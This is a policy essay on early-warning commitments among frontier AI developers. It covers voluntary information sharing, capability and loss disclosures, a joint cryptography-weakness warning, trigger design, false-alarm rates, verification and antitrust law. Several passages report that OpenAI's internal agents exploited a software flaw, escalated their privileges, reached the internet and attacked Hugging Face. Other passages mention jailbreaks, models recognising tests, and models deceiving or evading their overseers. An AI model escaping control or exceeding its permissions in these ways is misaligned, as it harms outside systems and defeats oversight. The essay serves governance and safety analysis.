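Developers have promised each other very little. In 2023 they told the White House that they would work towards sharing information about risks, and six of them now belong to an industry forum whose members may share such information. But none of their main published promises obliges a developer to warn a rival about a specified danger within a set time. They seem to have volunteered most of what they have told each other and the US government since 2025, including news of weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

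### The 2023 White House clause

In the second of the eight White House commitments, companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". The clause covers dangerous or emergent capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and trust and safety risks in general. These categories include most of the risk signals anyone would want to hear about.

In the full text, which OpenAI published on its website, the companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats, but the text only encourages companies to share it. A company could join, discover that its newest model can plan a serious cyberattack, and not tell the other members without breaking its promise. Wang and colleagues' finding that all sixteen signatories had joined some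 forum is therefore poor evidence that they were warning each other.

The companies also meant the commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. California and the EU have since passed laws on frontier AI, so a company could argue that part of the clause has lapsed.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments. It later spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could safely share. In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that it covers:

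- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be responsible and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

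The firms have made an agreement that permits them to share information but does not require them to. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and says that it "enables signatories to share".

Only Forum members take part in the agreement. In June, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His list did not include any Chinese developer, or SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord in September. If Google discovered a new way to steal models, the agreement would let it warn Meta but not SpaceXAI. The Forum plans a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and hopes to build more channels to governments.

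The public knows little about how members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three updates in fourteen months. In the February update, the Forum reports that members have shared all three kinds of information and used it to improve their safeguards. The update omits the number of warnings, their dates and the companies involved. Its examples are vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. None involves a company warning rivals about a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model. A company loses little by sharing a jailbreak, especially if it works on everyone's models, but telling rivals about a new capability shows them how far ahead the company is. A voluntary scheme will therefore probably produce many more warnings about jailbreaks than about capabilities.

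The blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copied their models. If the report is right, sharing information through the Forum works well when all the members have a commercial reason to do it.

The full agreement is not public. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that outsiders therefore can't tell how anyone would enforce it, if at all. It also argues that a private channel has an advantage, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers tell other laboratories about a serious risk when they would never approve a public statement. This is plausible, and it's a good reason to keep the warnings confidential, but not the agreement's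 rules.

In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) encourages developers to tell governments more. It suggests that a developer might brief an agency about a novel capability, a new kind of threat or early results from its own testing. These exchanges could be informal and "shaped by mutual agreement". The brief also calls for clearer protections for companies that share information.

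The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which some laws now require. The Forum's summary of the brief, hosted by the US standards agency NIST, describes incident reporting as happening after an incident, within a defined period, and usually going from industry to an authority. Developers can therefore share information before any harm occurs but don't have to, while duties with a deadline usually begin only after something has gone wrong. An early-warning commitment would create a duty to share information by a deadline, before harm occurs.

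### Promises in safety frameworks

Some developers have promised in their safety frameworks to tell governments about risks, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind firmly promised to tell other developers. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level. That promise was definite and its trigger fairly clear, although Anthropic itself decided when a model had reached it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said more cautiously that it would aim to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

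Companies can rewrite these documents on their own and may have more than one. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its main policy. Anyone relying on a promise to notify a government would need to check which document contains it and whether it is still in the latest version.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published new ideas about pacing within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for American legislation and described steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily.

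Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its security and alignment work first. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. The company is also moving staff to safety work. Under a rule it is trying out, it will wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it for research on making the next generation more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

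These steps concern Anthropic's own conduct and do not include a promise to alert other developers. Amodei's closest proposal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), is for Congress to require companies to report serious incidents publicly and assess risks before they train a new model or use it internally. He also wants them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Under such a law, other developers would learn about serious incidents at the same time as the public, which might be too late if they were about to make the same mistake.

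A rival can't easily check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in its stock market prospectus of 26 October. That was five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. The critic believes that Anthropic really did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

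In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. They also proposed that developers show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

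An agreement among developers to tell each other about such pauses, and the reasons for them, would help with this problem and would be much easier to reach than an agreement on how smart AI should be. Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards, but they did not commit OpenAI to telling its competitors about the next pause.

### Testing each other's models

Developers have sometimes gone further than they promised. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, looking for problems their own tests had missed. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they used publicly available models and announced the results on 27 August.

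According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse.

Anthropic's willingness to praise a competitor's model suggests that rivalry didn't spoil the exercise. But it came late for an early warning, since customers had been using GPT-4o for over a year. The exchange also left out models that each company was using only internally, and an internal OpenAI model later led the attack on Hugging Face. Musk's proposal that competitors get early access to each other's new models would improve the timing. No published promise required the 2025 exchange, and the exchange didn't oblige either company to hold another.

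### Publishing capability measurements

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published measurements that companies usually keep secret. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of its AI research was done by AI, how well the company oversaw its agents, and how it divided its computing power. Anthropic said it wanted the public, governments and other outsiders to see more of what happens inside AI companies.

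On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed something more sensitive in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of L, so researchers also call L "log-perplexity".

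On a test set taken from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

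Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. This is close to an early warning, although he gave it to everyone at once and doesn't say when OpenAI expects to reach that loss.

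He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He also proposed shared transparency standards. Both are still proposals, and OpenAI has not promised to tell anyone when it gets near a limit.

Other companies followed quickly. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as reporting a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. Unlike most companies' scores, Microsoft's can be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be partly an artefact of the measurement.

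Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its own figures, but feared that securities law would prevent this until 14 December because the company had just gone public. Anthropic published them on 4 December. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that he was "responding in kind". *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that his charts go back to the first Claude model in 2023. They include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and give overall capability scores as well as losses.

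About a month earlier, Anthropic had removed the test scores of unreleased models from METR's report. OpenAI's disclosure may have made secrecy less valuable, because a company gives away less when its main rival has already published similar data. But Anthropic's reversal suggests that its earlier redactions removed more than necessary.

Kaplan doubts that loss alone would work as a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used.

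| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also worries that developers would game the number or rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. He would combine capability tests with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor.

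His objection is convincing when applied to a limit, but it matters less for a warning. A developer that saw an unexpectedly large drop in a model's loss could tell others that something had changed before anyone knew what the finished model could do. It would then need to send them further results after reinforcement learning.

No earlier promise clearly required either company to publish these curves. In 2023 companies promised public reports on major new releases, which would not cover models still used only internally. Altman connected OpenAI's disclosure to the White House accord, in which companies agreed to establish safety standards, but he presented the disclosure as a way to advance that work, not as a requirement of the accord.

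### The weaknesses in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their discoveries in cryptography more selectively. In a joint statement that OpenAI published in December 2026, they said that "in recent months," while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the public faces no immediate threat from them.

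The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. That week, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to the newer standards without delay. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz mentions a separate statement in which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two developers in calling for a rapid move. OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement on Saturday 5 December.

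The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and their statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. Keeping the methods secret is clearly right, since an attacker could use them before organisations have replaced their old cryptography. Whether to withhold the dates is less clear. They might help an attacker work out which models or research led to the discoveries, but without them outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported "promptly", because the published account would fit a delay of either two days or two months. The companies could give the dates privately to a congressional committee or another trusted body.

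The companies also haven't disclosed when they told each other. The timing matters because two teams found weaknesses independently. If only one had, it might reasonably have hoped that nobody else would for some time. Two separate discoveries suggest that a third team could make one, and perhaps already has. The US government could draw that conclusion once it had both reports, but neither company could until it was told about the other's discovery. An organization that receives warnings from several developers can therefore learn something that no single developer knows.

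The 2023 clause encouraged companies to share such information with governments, but set no deadline and didn't require them to report it. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers dangerous cyber capabilities, and would have allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to tell each other and the other members. Whether they used it is not public. The two companies' warning is probably the best recent example of a useful early warning from developers, and it depended on both choosing to give it.

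### The hotline with China

In September 2026, the White House took steps to establish an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay. The hotline would be between governments, so it involves no promise by developers.

A hotline between Washington and Beijing could be valuable if an American company's agents escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, because Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But the US government could explain what was happening only if the company had told it. In July, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for days before hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A faster incident would leave the developer less time to alert the government.

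## What should an early-warning commitment specify?

An early-warning commitment should specify what triggers a warning, who receives it, how quickly, and what it contains. It should also specify who else may see the warning, what the recipients must do, how the sender corrects a mistake, and how outsiders could tell if the company held something back. Companies and governments should agree on these points before there is anything to warn about, because afterwards they will be short of time and the company with the news may have commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

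Public communication about the cryptography warnings in December 2026 was confused, apparently because nobody had settled in advance what the public would be told. On the Monday, Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for immediate upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. The joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) also published, did not come until the Saturday. It explained that the reported weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics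 behind most of the newer standards.

### Why promise in advance?

A company loses something by warning others. It may have to delay a product, admit a mistake or let rivals see how far ahead it is. Let c be that loss, h the harm the company itself avoids by warning, and e the harm everyone else avoids. A company that considers only its own interests warns when h > c, but the warning is worth sending whenever h + e > c. When c lies between h and h + e, such a company won't send a warning that is worth sending.

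Suppose a warning would cost a developer $50 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, $30 million of which would fall on the developer. Keeping quiet would save the developer a net $20 million and cost everyone else $970 million.

The cryptography case fits this model. OpenAI and Anthropic use the vulnerable cryptography themselves, and now plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. So they had a lot to gain from the warning, and they could give it without telling rivals anything useful. A developer that found its newest model unusually good at deceiving its overseers would gain much less from telling anyone.

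Developers have more reason to commit to sharing warnings before any of them has made a discovery, because a developer that has already made one can only lose by sending that warning. Suppose six developers each expect to make one such discovery, and each warning saves each recipient $30 million. A developer that joins the scheme loses $20 million on the warning it sends and gains $150 million from the five it receives, so all six should be willing to sign.

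This assumes the six are roughly equal. A leading developer that expected to send five warnings for each one it received would lose $100 million and gain $30 million, so it would need some other reason to join, such as public pressure or a law.

The commitment also needs a penalty for breaking it. If a developer forfeits a deposit B when caught breaking it, and the chance of being caught is q, the developer warns when h + qB > c. With the figures above, a deposit of just over $20 million is enough if others discover every breach, but it has to exceed $80 million if they discover only one in four.

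Advance promises also have a political advantage, because people can agree on them while disagreeing about whether the danger is close. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer makes this point about "if-then commitments", under which a company adopts certain protections if a model gains a certain ability.

### Three designs

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by who should receive it. Details of how a developer trains its models would go only to government. Information about dangerous capabilities, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some, which gives each a reason to join. Some reports would be anonymous to other developers but not to government bodies with good security. Developers could also pay a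 deposit and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith.

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues published examples of what to report, including evidence that a model could compromise cryptographic systems. But they leave open when a developer should report, which could be, for example, a set number of days before release or whenever a model crosses a threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which proposes a system modeled on how security researchers disclose software flaws. Whoever finds a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass serious ones to "defenders", such as government agencies and other AI companies.

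In one scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency, which verifies the result, and federal agencies then use the model to find weaknesses to patch. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves very little with it. The scenario is optimistic about how fast infrastructure operators install patches, but it clearly shows why a few months' notice could matter.

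When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, an executive order required American developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A coordinator would now need new legislation or voluntary reports. The idea remains popular. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks improved information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a sharing centre that would include data centre operators and national security agencies as well as developers.

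*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a warning trigger an automatic response. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers receive notice and stop similar work too. Investigators study the capability, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require it, but they find the shared auditor particularly promising in the meantime. A shared auditor has a big advantage for warnings because it notifies the other developers itself, so the company that failed the test doesn't get to decide whether they are told.

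The drawback of an automatic pause is that it gives developers more reason to avoid finding anything. It would greatly raise c in the model above, because each warning would idle researchers and delay products as well as cause embarrassment and some loss of secrecy. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that a developer could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals or catch up with them. Competition law is a further problem. Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal agreement to pause carries much more legal risk than voluntary pausing. It would be better to promise warnings separately and decide on pauses case by case.

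### Choosing the triggers

Four kinds of event could trigger a warning. The wording in the table is invented.

| Trigger | Wording that someone could check | How early it comes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | "A model completes a hacking task on the agreed list that no earlier model completed." | Possibly during training | Tests miss some abilities, and models may recognise them |
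| Incident or near miss | "An agent gains internet access that nobody gave it." | Often before serious harm | The company may not notice in time |
| Safeguard failure | "One method defeats a safeguard on most of the test requests." | Usually before an attacker uses it | Minor failures are common and could swamp the recipients |
| Speed of AI research | "We cannot rule out that AI has doubled our pace of research." | Perhaps months before the resulting models | Companies measure it differently and treat it as secret |

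Capability tests are the obvious choice, but *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk, and that clear red lines are even harder to draw. Kinniment and colleagues also found that some of the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure. These are strong objections to a threshold that stops development, but they matter less for a warning, because a developer can report that a model did something new without saying exactly how dangerous that is.

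Pretraining loss is available earlier, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though the forecast excludes any gains from later reinforcement learning.

How early an incident warning comes depends on the exact wording of its trigger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in a piece of network software, gave themselves extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access before attacking Hugging Face. A trigger that covered unauthorised internet access would have applied before the attack, provided OpenAI had noticed, while one that required damage to an outside system would have applied only afterwards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests tools to detect agents that start unauthorised training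 runs, and such a run would also make a good near-miss trigger.

The speed of research is the hardest to specify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that real-time indicators of rapid capability gains do not yet exist, and suggests tracking, for example, how many experiments AI agents run and how often they make errors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that governments consider requiring standardised reports on such indicators, which would at least let a recipient compare two companies.

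In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen metrics and warn that none is good enough alone. They would be particularly concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work. That combination would make a better trigger for a warning than speed alone, since a company can speed up and still check its work properly.

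Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a warning can depend on the way its trigger treats uncertainty. The company's central estimate of its acceleration was just below a factor of two, so a trigger that required the central estimate to reach two would have produced no warning. A warning would have followed if the trigger had applied unless the company was confident of being below two. The second wording will cause more false alarms, but it is better because the purpose is to warn early.

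Any list of dangers will also be incomplete, so a commitment needs a general clause for unlisted ones, which a named safety officer could invoke without the chief executive's agreement.

### How many warnings would be true?

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. If 2% of the models a company checks have a dangerous ability, and the test detects 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, about 73% of the flagged models will be harmless.

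Of 10,000 models checked, 200 are dangerous, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless models, so only 180 of the 670 warnings, or about 27%, are true.

If the company warns only when a second, independent test with the same error rates agrees, it will issue warnings for 162 of the dangerous models (81%) and about 25 of the harmless ones. About 87% of its warnings will then be correct, but it will miss 38 dangerous models, up from 20.

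The gain depends on the tests being independent. Two tests that share a flawed question will tend to produce the same errors. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the harmless models that the first had flagged, 245 false alarms would remain and only about 40% of warnings would be true. A second evaluator with its own methods therefore adds much more than a repeat of the first test.

Whether a 27% chance that a warning is true is good enough depends on what the recipient will do. A response is worthwhile when that chance, multiplied by the harm the response would prevent if the warning is true, exceeds the burden of responding. The harm prevented therefore has to be at least 3.7 times the burden at 27%, but only about 1.15 times at 87%. Asking another developer to check its own logs easily passes at 27% because the check takes little effort, but asking it to halt a training run might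 not.

So a company should send a provisional warning to a few recipients after one positive result, and a confirmed warning more widely after a second. Recipients can then take minor precautions after the first test, which detects 90% of dangerous models, and save disruptive ones for warnings that are probably true. The figures will change as models improve. If 20% of models were dangerous, about 82% of single-test warnings would be true.

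### Recipients, deadlines and content

The closest precedent for a duty to warn is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had announced the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the fallout. If an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border, the convention requires the country where it happened to notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

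The convention therefore directs warnings to those who might be harmed, whereas Kolt and colleagues would direct them to developers that contribute. Reciprocity gives companies a reason to join, but it could leave a vulnerable developer uninformed, and that developer's model could harm everyone if it were stolen or misbehaved. According to the legal site Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies as members. A sensible compromise would be to send urgent protective advice to every developer exposed to the danger and limit detailed analysis to those that contribute.

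At least one recipient of the warning should have a purely defensive job. An intelligence agency that learns of a weakness in widely used software may be tempted to exploit it, so a company might reasonably hesitate to report one only to such an agency.

The nuclear convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours. O'Brien and colleagues list missing deadlines among the faults of AI reporting. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets specific deadlines for reporting software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. AI developers could adopt similar stages for incidents and capability tests. The clock should start when anyone at the company first has the result, because executives could otherwise delay the warning by debating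 what the result means.

An early-warning commitment should require regular reports on the speed of research. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows by about two-thirds between quarterly reports, so monthly reports would be safer.

An early warning can be short. Under the nuclear convention, states first report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then its cause and likely development, with regular updates. An equivalent AI warning would state what the company observed and when, whether anyone outside a small team can use the model, how confident the company is, and whether other developers' models are likely to have the same problem. It should also state what the company has left out. Kolt and colleagues propose that incident reports describe the dangerous behaviour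 without revealing the model's design, training methods, computing power or data.

An early-warning commitment should also use firm verbs such as "will". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework only 50% for information sharing because of words such as "may" and "aim to". The framework already lists useful things to report, including test results and plans for reducing the risk. If it said "will" and gave a deadline, it would be close to a real commitment.

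### Secrecy, replies and corrections

O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to respond only if attackers don't yet know about a capability or can't get access to it. That justifies keeping a warning secret at first, but not indefinitely. Google's Project Zero team normally gives a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing the details. A warning about an AI capability could have a similar time limit, after which the sender would have to justify keeping it secret.

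Aviation uses a different kind of confidentiality. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but these protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

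The anonymity would be hard to copy, because there are many thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers might identify a company from the tests it describes. The limited protection from penalties is more promising. A company could receive some leniency for an honest mistake that it promptly reported, but none for hiding one. Employees who send a warning in good faith need similar protection from their employer.

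The commitment should also require recipients to confirm receipt within a day, check whether their own systems have the same problem, report back, and not use the information to compete. O'Brien and colleagues list many further responses. For example, governments can order tests of similar models, and cloud companies can refuse to host a dangerous model.

The commitment should also specify what a recipient may demand of the sender. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Both companies appear to be continuing it, and they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Whoever is right, a developer that expects to be ordered to stop work after sending a warning will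 be slower to send the next one. It should at least know in advance whether such a request is binding and how to contest it.

Some warnings will be wrong, so each should be labeled provisional, confirmed or withdrawn, and a provisional warning should lapse after perhaps two weeks unless the sender confirms it. Corrections should go to everyone who received the original. Companies shouldn't be penalized for honest false alarms, because they would then wait until they were certain before warning anyone. Alaga and Schuett worry that repeated alarms could lead people to ignore justified ones. A shared record of past warnings would help by showing recipients whether about a quarter of provisional warnings proved true or hardly any did. If a warning is likely to leak, the sender and the government should also draft a short public statement on the first day.

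### Should the triggers be public?

Outsiders can learn something from a company's silence only if the triggers for a warning are public. Silence then means that either no trigger has occurred or the company has broken its promise, and an employee or evaluator can recognise which. Publishing the triggers also makes it harder for a company to raise a threshold quietly when a model gets close to it.

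There are three main arguments against publishing the triggers. Developers might train models to score just below the threshold. An attacker could learn which abilities a company expects to see soon, or work out from a sudden government announcement which trigger had been met. And a company that has to defend its triggers in public may choose ones that will rarely be met.

Gaming is a weak objection to publishing triggers, as it was to publishing evaluation terms, because the developer already knows its own triggers. Alaga and Schuett recommend private test questions and some secrecy about methods to make gaming harder, but they also want enough openness for other researchers to spot a dishonest alarm. The risk of helping attackers is more serious. If a published trigger named one encryption algorithm and an emergency announcement soon followed, attackers would know where to look. A trigger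 that covered "widely used cryptography" would reveal much less.

Unambitious triggers are a danger, but they are easier to criticise when they are public. On balance, companies should publish each trigger in general terms, along with the deadline and the type of recipient. They should share test questions and exact cut-offs in hazardous fields only with evaluators and the government.

### Checking that nothing was held back

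A government that breaks the nuclear convention by hiding a large accident will probably be found out, because radiation drifts across borders. A model's new ability leaves no such trace outside the company, so someone has to check the company's own records to find it.

Embedded evaluators could check whether a company sent every warning its published triggers required. Anthropic already plans for its evaluators to report incidents and monitor key metrics. For this check, evaluators would need the full list of monitoring alerts, test results and incident reports, including those that staff had closed as unimportant. They would apply the triggers themselves and compare their results with the log of warnings sent. Recipients should keep their own log, so that the company couldn't later add a missing warning to its log unnoticed.

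The evaluators should check every serious alert and a random sample of the rest. If a company had failed to report 5% of the alerts that met a trigger, a random sample of 60 such alerts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unreported alert. Many companies would have fewer than 60 such alerts in a year, so the evaluators could check them all. They could then publish how many alerts met a trigger, how many warnings the company sent, and how long it took to send them, without describing any of the dangers.

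O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle disagreements between an evaluator and a company about how serious a finding is. For warnings, a simple solution is to send the warning marked as disputed if the evaluator thinks an event met the trigger and the company disagrees.

A company could also avoid warnings by not running the tests, so evaluators should check that scheduled tests took place. Each month, a senior executive could sign a statement listing the tests completed and confirming that no unreported trigger had occurred. Even in months without a warning, the company would then be making a specific claim that could turn out to be false.

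Information from before training gives another check. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that companies disclose the expected length of a training run, its computing power, its data and the capabilities they expect. These should be roughly consistent, so a recipient would have good reason to question a developer that used far more computing power than before but reported no new abilities.

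Drills can test whether the system works under pressure. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises under the nuclear convention, from checks that contacts answer to full-scale simulated accidents. At an AI developer, an evaluator could place an invented test result in the company's records and measure how long a warning took to reach the right person at another company or agency. Two people at each organization would know about the drill and could stop it before anyone alerted the public or sold shares. If 18 of 20 planted results led to a warning within the deadline, the company could claim a success rate of around 90%, though with so few drills the true rate could easily be 70%.

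Drills would mainly expose carelessness, such as an unread inbox or an engineer who didn't know whom to call. They test honesty poorly if the executives know that a result is invented, because the executives then have no reason to suppress it. The evaluator should therefore not tell the executives who approve warnings that the result is invented, and should still compare real alerts with real warnings.

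## Does competition law let rival developers warn each other?

US antitrust law almost certainly lets developers warn each other about a hazard, but it may well forbid them to respond by jointly delaying their products. Warnings that also reveal a company's commercial plans are harder cases, so an early-warning commitment needs to keep those plans out of warnings.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own doesn't break Section 1, because it hasn't made an agreement. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them.

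Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not the companies' customers. A cautious company lawyer would not want to rely on a court taking that view.

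Courts usually assess an exchange of information under the rule of reason too. The result depends mainly on what the companies shared and what it let them do. Rivals who know each other's future plans can compete less hard without discussing it, so a court may treat the exchange as harmful or as evidence of a hidden agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent appeals over software that recommends prices, both of which depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

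An early-warning commitment is clearly an agreement, especially if it has deadlines and penalties. Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating) would also prove an illegal agreement. This is much less of a problem for warnings, because the same features would prove only that the companies had agreed to tell each other about dangers, which doesn't stop anyone from making or selling anything.

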